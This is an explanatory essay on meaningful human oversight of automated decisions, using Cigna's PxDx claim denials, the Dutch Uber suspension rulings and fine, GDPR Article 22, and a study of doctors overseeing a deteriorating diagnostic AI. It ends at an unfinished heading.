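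The AI Act arguably avoids part of this problem. It requires oversight in addition to accuracy and risk management, and under the draft guidelines a system gets no exemption for having a human reviewer. This weakens the charge that human oversight is used to justify bad algorithms, but doesn't refute it, because a provider must declare that its system meets the requirements, including Article 14, before selling it. If an auditor accepts a stop button and a training certificate as proof, the declaration reassures the public in the way Green describes.

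Another answer is that people's failures depend on their working conditions. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions imply this, as does the finding that training on a system's failures can reduce automation bias. On this view, Green has shown that badly arranged oversight fails, which is a reason to arrange it better. Settling the dispute then requires evidence about particular workplaces. Green's proposal has an advantage here because it makes the agency produce that evidence before anyone depends on the system. But the proposal is expensive for the same reasons experiments are, and an agency that has already signed a contract with a supplier will be tempted to find that its reviewers perform well.

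Johann Laux, who with Baum compared gates and switches, takes a position between the two. He keeps the human overseer but designs institutions on the assumption that the overseer may be incompetent, biased or self-interested. Under his six principles, as the EDPS summarizes them, organizations must justify the deployment, rotate or limit the terms of people in supervisory roles, have several people decide together, and keep each body's mandate narrow. Affected people must be able to go to court. Organizations must also disclose whether their oversight is genuine or symbolic and publish the results of tests on it.

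The first and last of these principles come close to what Green wants, but they don't require public approval in advance. If the benefits office's tests went badly, Green's rule would keep the system out of use until the office could prove that its reviewers catch the errors. Under Laux's principles, the office might already be sending letters, but it would have to publish the result, and the woman with the insurance payout could take the office to court.

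## Health insurers: doctors' sign-off on claims flagged by software

Patients in the United States have sued the insurer Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people, over whether its doctors really reviewed refusals that software had prepared. The software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares codes with a list, so it is much simpler than most of what people now call AI. But Cigna's doctors are in the same position as the caseworker in the benefits office, because the software proposes a refusal and a person has to sign it.

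### How PxDx worked

The investigative newsroom ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum described the system in March 2023, using internal Cigna documents and interviews with former staff. A medical bill carries one code for the test or procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it accepts as grounds for paying for each procedure. If the two codes match on that list, the software approves the claim. If they don't, it marks the claim for denial as "not medically necessary" and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

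Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former employees, Cigna's medical directors signed PxDx denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them told the reporters. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000. Every month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

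The batches made economic sense for Cigna. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, said the company had previously paid many small claims without looking at them because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Former executives said an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, cost up to a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review could have cost more than that, so the savings depended on doctors spending very little time on each claim.

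### Cigna's reply

In its public response, Cigna calls PxDx "a simple process" that speeds up payments to physicians for about 50 common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, including chemical peels and vitamin D tests. Cigna says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. The check happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. A physician whose claim is denied can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code or appeal, and physicians in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for the difference. Cigna adds that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

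The 94% figure shows that PxDx speeds up payment, but it is little help in judging the doctors' reviews, because doctors see only the remaining 6%. If the same percentages held in those two months of 2022, the software checked about five million claims, paid 4.7 million by itself and passed 300,000 to doctors for denial.

Cigna's better argument is that a doctor has little to judge in these cases. Its policy lists more than 200 diagnosis codes that justify a vitamin D test, and a claim with none of them falls outside the policy no matter how long a doctor reviews it. *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, an article in the trade publication RACmonitor, similarly notes that Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, also ties payment for many tests to particular diagnoses. It criticizes ProPublica for leaving out which diagnosis codes the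 physician in its main example had submitted. ProPublica says Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds.

Cigna's argument works only if the code on the bill is right. If a physician's office chose the wrong code, the patient's file may show the mistake, but a doctor who looks only at the codes will not see it. Cigna leaves it to the physician to notice the mistake and resubmit the claim. Cigna also labels the denials "not medically necessary." That is a medical judgment, which is why states want a doctor to make it. If a denial involves no such judgment, Cigna could tell patients that the codes do not match.

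### What a reviewer can inspect in 1.2 seconds

Denying 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, less than a third of one full-time doctor's working time over two months. At five minutes each, it takes 25,000 hours, which would occupy about 75 full-time doctors over the same period. The medical director who denied 121,000 claims would have needed about 40 hours at the faster pace and more than 10,000 at the slower one.

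The last column of this table is a rough estimate, which assumes that a doctor reads about four words a second.

| Time per claim | Time for 300,000 claims | What the doctor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | About five words, such as the name of the test |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 hours | Both codes and the relevant lines of the coverage policy |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | The codes, the policy, recent notes and test results, but not a long medical history |

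An average of 1.2 seconds leaves room for a few careful reviews, but at most one claim in 250 can have received five minutes, even if all the others took no time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides in the lawsuit filed together, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other. Even if the true average were ten times higher, 12 seconds would be too short to read a patient's notes.

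A doctor could spend five minutes on a claim and still miss a wrong diagnosis code if the claim came with only basic information. In the same filing, Cigna says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even the patient's race and gender.

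Reading the files can reveal errors of this kind. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, interviewed Debby Day, a former medical director in a different part of Cigna's business, who reviewed requests for approval before treatment. She read the medical records and found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one case a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but a nurse had entered the mother as the patient. Day corrected the entry, which prevented an almost certain denial. She also cleared fewer cases than many colleagues, and she said that in late 2020 her bosses warned her to work faster or risk dismissal.

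An auditor could not tell Day's work from a batch denial using a log of signatures, because both would appear as a claim number, a doctor's name and the word "denied". Signature times would help a little, since fifty denials signed in the same second suggest a batch, but a doctor might have read fifty files during the morning and then signed all the denials together. The auditor would need to know which documents the doctor opened and for how long, as in the fuller log described for the benefits office. Even that would show only that the file was on the doctor's screen, so the auditor would also have to re-examine some of the denials.

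### Appeals and reversals

Cigna and its former executives point out that patients and physicians can appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. This doctor had apparently considered the records, which suggests that access to the file does not guarantee a sensible decision. Van Terheyden then went to an independent reviewer, who decided seven months after the test that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

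Few people appeal denials. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Across health insurers, PBS cites federal data showing more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them.

People who appeal often win. In a follow-up article, ProPublica reported on a letter to Cigna from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. She wrote that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that provide Medicare benefits) appealed about one in five denials of requests for advance approval, and that about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. These were not PxDx cases, and she asked Cigna for the corresponding PxDx figures.

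The 80% figure covers only denials that patients appealed, so it is not the error rate for all denials. Suppose patients appeal 20 out of 100 denials and win 16, and every appeal reaches the right answer. The error rate for all 100 could then be anywhere from 16%, if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, to 96%, if all of those were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true rate below 80%, but the appeals data are not enough to work out how far below.

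The same caution applies to the widely repeated claim that UnitedHealth, another large insurer, uses an AI system with a 90% error rate. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the story goes back to a November 2023 lawsuit over software called nH Predict, and that the lawsuit has since survived a major challenge. The 90% in the complaint refers to denials reversed on appeal.

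For PxDx, a 5% appeal rate would mean 15,000 appeals out of 300,000 denials, leaving 285,000 that no appeal reviewer examined. Some of those claims may have been paid after a physician resubmitted them with a new code, which does not count as an appeal. Patients who were never billed had no reason to complain. Others "grumble but still write a check", according to Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive. Without figures on resubmissions and bills, nobody outside Cigna can tell how large each group is.

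### The lawsuit

Cigna members sued the company in federal court in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

The members' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Judge Drozd rejected a reading of the plans under which an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. His reasoning comes close to a legal definition of nominal oversight,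 though it rests on allegations that Cigna disputes. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Cigna won on two other points, one of which was the claim for unpaid benefits. Drozd dismissed that claim because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The remaining claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, and the plaintiffs could win on them without proving that any particular denial was wrong. One remedy they seek is an order requiring Cigna to change its process.

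Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their claims about PxDx, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that PxDx denials come with a particular kind of letter and that these three had not received one. They had no evidence to the contrary. A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but he said he learned about its use on his claims only from ProPublica's article. Insurers hold the records that patients need to challenge the process. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that patients commonly struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claim when the insurer says it did not.

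The plaintiffs have since obtained many of them. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had begun to question its witnesses. The two sides proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent everyone affected, with the last brief on it due in March 2027. An earlier order had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut. Neither case has reached a judgment on the evidence, and Cigna contests the reported figure of 1.2 seconds.

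### Rules about who decides, and on what information

The California provision in the Cigna case predates the current concern about AI. It allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request as medically unnecessary. Drozd read it as requiring the qualified person to make the decision, although on its face it requires only that one be involved.

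California has since made this explicit in Senate Bill 1120, the "Physicians Make Decisions Act", which took effect on 1 January 2025. *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software in the review process, as Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024) note in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, and the ban does not stop software from approving claims. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer gains little by arguing that its code-matching program is not an algorithm.

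SB 1120 therefore requires a doctor to take part in the review and also regulates part of the review's quality. A doctor who sees only two codes has not considered the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum review time and does not expressly require a record of what the doctor opened, so a regulator may have trouble proving a violation. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime, according to a digest from the California Legislature (2025), and an analysis by the California Assembly also describes administrative penalties. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of review times, denials or reversals before and after the law took effect. State insurance law generally does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves. The US Department of Labor regulates those employers' plans.

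Other states are following. The law firm Reed Smith warned after the Cigna ruling that new bills might restrict algorithms that insurers have used for years. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from another source. Its wording targets batch signing more directly than California's, but the law is too recent for there to be evidence of its effect.

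Federal rules in force since 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and to have a physician or other professional with relevant expertise review denials. These rules also address both whether a human reviews a denial and the quality of that review. They do not cover Cigna's commercial plans, and public figures on appeals do not separate the rules' effect from other factors.

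Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI and other software to review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and certain nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must make any final decision that a request fails Medicare's coverage rules. Medicare also expects clinicians to follow standardized, evidence-based procedures.

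The companies, however, earn a share of the spending their reviews prevent, adjusted for quality. This gives them a reason to prefer denials, and their clinicians may feel the pressure that Day described. Savings alone cannot show whether the clinicians review well, because a clinician who signs every proposed denial also reduces spending. To find out, Medicare would have to publish review times and reversal rates, and have independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

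## Uber: drivers suspended by software

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), found that the ride-hailing company Uber had suspended drivers without any human taking part, whereas at Cigna a doctor had at least signed each denial. In August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, and no court has issued a final ruling on the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

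### How drivers lost their accounts

Uber drivers get their work through an app, so they can't earn money from rides if Uber deactivates their accounts. The company's software looked for signs of fraud. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, mentions drivers taking unnecessary detours that inflate the fare and accepting trips they don't intend to complete. Uber also tracked customer ratings. Suspected fraud led to a temporary deactivation, and low ratings led to a temporary or permanent one.

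These signals can have innocent explanations, which someone could quickly learn by asking the driver. He may have taken a detour because the police had closed a road, or cancelled several trips in a row because his car had broken down.

In 2020 a French human rights organization, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The case went to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The complaint covered more than suspensions, and according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), it had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU. The AP ruled on the automated suspensions six years after the complaint.

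### Two reviewers in Kraków

Drivers from the UK and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam after it permanently deactivated their accounts for fraud. They argued that software alone had made the decision, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Uber replied that its software only flagged accounts. A specialized team then investigated, and two of its members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", as the law firm De Clercq reports in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

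In a separate case that year, drivers complained that Uber had removed them automatically, without proper consideration. The same court ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week, but only because Uber had not appeared to defend itself. Uber called the judgment "automatic and not considered" and said it would contest it, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*.

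On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion about the two reviewers. For three of the four drivers, it held that Uber had not shown that the reviewers' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and that internal protocols required the reviewers to examine other facts and circumstances before confirming it.

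Gaps in Uber's evidence counted against it. Uber did not explain how the reviewers influenced the decisions, and TaxiPoint reports that it did not make their qualifications clear. The reviewers worked remotely in Kraków, Poland, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted the three drivers. The messages telling these drivers they had lost their accounts mentioned no specific conduct. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

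The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and it told him in its message what he had supposedly done. The court considered it plausible that a person had really intervened.

The District Court accepted the description of the review procedure, but the Court of Appeal, which heard a similar one, wanted evidence that the reviewers had made a difference in these cases. Uber might have won if it had kept records of what its reviewers opened, whom they called and how often they rejected the software's alerts. Such records could also have weakened its case by showing that reviewers confirmed every alert within seconds.

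An interview is fairly weak evidence of a real review, because a company could telephone every driver and deactivate the account regardless of what the driver said. But an interview does let the driver explain, for example, that the road was closed, which gives the reviewer information that the software did not have.

The Court of Appeal also ordered Uber to explain its decisions to the three drivers. According to the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") (Metikoš, 2023), such an explanation must include the factors that the system took into account and, at an aggregate level, their respective weight, and must be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court answered that these concerns could not justify withholding everything,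 since Uber could give a partial explanation.

Six months later, two of the drivers still had no adequate explanation. In October 2023 the District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU. Uber again cited trade secrets and said human teams had reviewed the decisions. A driver without union support would probably have given up long before this point.

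### The regulator's fine

The AP's decision of 17 August 2026 mostly concerns temporary suspensions and deactivations for low ratings. According to CNIL's summary, the AP found that these involved no human intervention. The court cases concerned permanent deactivations for fraud, for which Uber could cite two human reviewers.

| Reason | Temporary deactivation | Permanent deactivation |
|---|---|---|
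| Suspected fraud | AP: no human took part. Uber: usually brief | Court of Appeal: Uber did not show a real review for three drivers. Uber: two employees had to agree |
| Low ratings | AP: no human took part | AP: sometimes no human took part. Uber: never automated |

The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. It says that Uber has since stopped both violations.

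Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. It denies ever having automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP on a point of fact. A log of who decided each case, and when, would help considerably in resolving that disagreement.

Uber also argues that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. At that rate, it would have deactivated 630 in the five years from 2018 to 2022, and the fine would come to about €1.3 million for each. But this count leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been far more common. The AP has not published a total, according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Rijo also reports that the fine is 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5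 billion, and that the legal maximum is 4%.

Uber's point that suspensions were usually brief may matter in the appeal, because Article 22 covers only decisions with serious effects. An hour's suspension on a quiet afternoon might not qualify, but a week without income surely would.

None of the fine goes to the drivers. The digital-rights group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters it is preparing a class action for compensation.

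### What Article 22 forbids and what it grants

Article 22 applies when a company makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things like a person's reliability or performance at work. The Court of Appeal found that Uber's decisions had both kinds of effect, because they ended the drivers' contracts and cut off their work.

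The EU's Court of Justice and the data protection authorities read the article's "right not to be subject to" such decisions as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. A company may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the affected person may still demand three things:

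- human intervention, so that someone at the company looks at the decision;
- a chance to give their own point of view;
- a means of contesting the decision.

These rights let the driver challenge the result himself, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act is about what the overseer can do.

A decision still rests "solely" on software if the human reviewer is a token one with no influence on the result. As Metikoš explains, the data protection authorities' joint guidelines of 2018 require more than symbolic involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, a company could escape the rule by paying someone to click "confirm" all day, or by having an employee sign decisions in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did.

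If a person properly reviewed a driver's case, Article 22 does not cover the decision and gives the driver no right to contest it. The Court of Appeal also limited the right to an explanation of the system's logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticizes this because software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain if it persuades a court that its staff properly reviewed the decision, so courts have good reason to ask for evidence of that review.

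A pending Dutch class action would extend Article 22 to decisions that Uber makes continually. Stichting WIE International argues in a summary of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that Uber unlawfully automates which driver gets each ride and what the ride pays. Its economists' preliminary estimate is that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. If the court accepts these allegations, human review is hardly a practical remedy, since nobody can assess each ride before offering it. Uber would have to rely on an exception or set pay differently.

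### When a score decides

Sometimes one organization calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, rates how likely people are to repay, and banks use its scores when they consider loans. A woman with a poor score asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the result. The agency described its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It also maintained that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

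The Court of Justice rejected this defence on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had proposed much the same rule in March 2023. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) recounts his reasoning. He argued that if the score largely predetermines the refusal, the bank's step is a formality. A narrower reading would also leave a gap in people's protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have to.

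The SCHUFA judgment came eight months after the Uber judgments and concerned two separate organizations, but its reasoning also applies between departments of one company. If the reviewers in Kraków confirmed nearly every fraud alarm because the software had raised it, the alarm was in effect the decision.

It is harder to say how much reliance counts as strong. Suppose reviewers confirm 98 out of 100 alarms. As with the Spanish police officers who used Viogén, the rate alone doesn't show whether they are deferring to the software. An auditor could find out by adding 50 false alarms about trips known to be honest, without blocking the drivers. If the reviewers confirm 45 of those, they are deferring to the software, but if they confirm only two or three, they are reviewing the cases themselves and their 98% agreement on the other alarms is reassuring.

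### The UK's different default

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The new articles are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so they do not cover the suspensions from 2018 to 2022.

The new law uses the same test of "meaningful human involvement" as the UK's rules for the police. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. They could use this power to rule out token reviews or to approve weak ones.

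The bigger change is that UK companies may now generally make fully automated decisions with serious effects, which are unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies. Tighter limits apply in the UK if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, or relies on one particular legal ground. The company must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

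For a suspended driver, the EU and UK rules differ mainly in timing. Under the EU rule, a person should normally examine the case before he loses his income, while under the UK rule he may lose it first and have to ask for a human review afterwards, which may leave him unable to pay his rent while he waits.

The UK's approach has some merit. A prohibition on fully automated decisions gives companies a reason to hire token reviewers and call their decisions human. A company that may automate openly has less reason to do this, and can spend the money on a good appeals team. But some incentive remains, because a UK company can still avoid having to provide the four safeguards by claiming meaningful human involvement.

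The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance, published on 31 March, that will inform a later statutory code. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarizes the regulator's position that human involvement must be active and genuine, and that someone with the authority to change the outcome must be able to influence it before it takes effect. By this test, a suspension that takes effect immediately is solely automated, even if someone reviews it the next morning.

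Earlier ICO guidance described the reviewer's work in more detail. According to Pinsent Masons' *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like*, reviewers must weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, considering all the data that went into it as well as other factors. They need training on when the system is likely to mislead them, and should be able to explain why they accepted or rejected its output. Someone who looks only at a fraud score and clicks "agree" does not meet most of these standards.

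Many employers would fail them too. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about their recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

In a report on AI published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. The government science adviser Tom Crick, writing in a personal capacity, quotes the finding in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) and adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available.

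The committee's findings do not bind companies or courts. The committee also called for an AI bill, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

### Reviewing one suspension

Even accurate software can flag more honest drivers than dishonest ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 drivers cheat in a given month, and the software flags 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 9,900 honest drivers, that adds 99 people. A reviewer who presumes that flagged drivers are guilty will then be wrong about 99 of the 189, or just over half.

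One of the 99 drivers drove nine kilometres further than expected on a trip to the airport because the police had closed the motorway. The detour added €14 to the fare. A meaningful review of his case would need something like the following steps, though no single law or judgment prescribes them all.

1. Uber decides whether it has to block him at all before the review. If a passenger reports an assault, waiting could be dangerous. For a disputed €14, Uber can hold back the money and let him keep driving.

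2. Uber shows him the evidence. He gets the time of the trip, a map of both routes, the difference in fare and the rule that he appears to have broken. Uber can keep the exact threshold to itself, since publishing it would help people to cheat just below it.

3. He gives his side, in a language he speaks well, and can send a photograph or the police notice about the closure. A person reads or hears this before deciding. If Uber has already blocked him, this should happen within a day or so.

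4. A reviewer who took no part in the first decision examines the trip. She looks at the route and his explanation before she sees the fraud score, so that the score doesn't steer her. She can also look up facts that neither the software nor the driver supplied, such as traffic reports. Uber does not reward her for speed or for agreeing with the software.

5. She can restore the account herself, without a manager's permission. She can also correct the record of the trip and remove the fraud mark from any other system that has received it.

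6. She writes down her reasons, and Uber sends them to him. They say which evidence she used and respond to his explanation. If she upholds the suspension, he needs to know why the closed motorway did not persuade her, and where he can take the dispute next.

7. The review has a deadline, and the account comes back automatically if Uber misses it, unless there is a specific danger to passengers. Without this default, Uber could keep him off the road simply by leaving his case in a queue. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work allows two weeks for answering a request for review, once member states have written it into national law. That is a long time for someone who is paid by the ride.

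8. If the suspension was wrong, Uber repays the income he lost. It can estimate this from his recent earnings. If he usually makes €120 a day after costs, missed ten working days and earned €300 elsewhere in that time, Uber owes him 10 × 120 − 300 = €900. It should add any bonus he missed, and make sure that the gap in his work does not count against him in the app.

Repaying honest drivers' lost income also gives Uber a reason to review cases quickly. In the example, 52% of the flagged drivers are honest. If Uber suspended every flagged driver and each earned €120 a day, a day's delay would cost it an average of about €62 per suspended driver, probably more than the cost of half an hour of a reviewer's time. If drivers bear the loss themselves, Uber saves money by letting them wait.

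## Medicine: doctors checking AI diagnoses and AI-drafted messages

In the Uber example, the reviewer looks at the driver's route before she sees the fraud score. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people work out their own answer before they see the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tried it with doctors whose AI system was gradually failing and found that it didn't help.

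### A heart-sound AI that got worse

The study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, had 48 participants. The researchers call them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each one. The researchers said the system had been right 96% of the time in validation, but they had edited the recommendations by hand so that the AI was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each recording with a picture of a different recording's sound wave, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

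Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Average accuracy on the recordings fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants rejected 58% of its recommendations there and accepted the other 42%, even though they were wrong.

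In the group that answered first, participants' unassisted accuracy stayed roughly level throughout. From the second block on, it was higher than the accuracy participants reached with the AI's help.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. Participants never learned the right answers during the procedure, so their main clue was how often the AI disagreed with them. Some arithmetic makes the result less surprising. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

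| Block | Wrong AI recommendations out of 10 | Expected disagreements out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.5 |

The AI's errors quadruple between the first and second blocks, but her disagreements with it rise by only half, and chance alone can easily move her count by one or two. The jump in the last block is easier to see, but by then she has been disagreeing with the AI for some time and may have concluded that she is bad at the task. Vinas, Blanco and Matute likewise found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

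### Why forming a view first did not help

Over the whole experiment, the two groups did about equally well. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the recommendation were right 52% of the time, and those who saw it first were right 65% of the time, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. But with 24 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 27 points, which is too uncertain to conclude that cognitive forcing does harm.

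Forcing gave participants an independent answer, but no reason to prefer it to the AI's. Consider again the doctor who is right 75% of the time, and suppose she believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The odds in favour of the AI are

0.96 × 0.25 to 0.04 × 0.75,

or eight to one. Given what the researchers told her, she is being quite reasonable when she drops her own answer. If she knew that the AI was now right only half the time, the odds would be three to one in her favour, and she would keep it. Lijo's AI reviewer had the same trouble when its instructions understated the error rate.

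In the last block, changing an answer to match the AI's could only make it worse, because the AI gave a wrong recommendation to participants whose first answer was right and agreed with those whose first answer was wrong.

The confidence ratings fit this account. In the group that answered first, participants became less confident in their unassisted answers, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Their confidence had dropped significantly by the third block, but their trust in the AI had not dropped significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

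In this laboratory test, participants had no patient in front of them and no vital signs, and the AI deteriorated much faster than a real system probably would. All participants completed the blocks in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. Work experience made no difference to the results, so the large share of students matters less than it might seem.

Forcing doctors to answer before they see the AI's answer may still be useful to the hospital, which can store their answers and keep comparing them with the AI's. In the example above, disagreements rise from 30% to 45% between the first and second blocks. One doctor with ten recordings can't distinguish that rise from chance, but a hospital with 1,000 would almost certainly notice it. Detecting malfunctions is work for the systemic layer of oversight, and Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals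 and developers are better placed to do it than busy doctors.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, in which the system did not influence care. The researchers found that the data differed from what they had used before, and that they had to reset the threshold at which the system flags a mammogram. A radiologist reading one image at a time would have had little chance of discovering this.

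### Editing a draft reply

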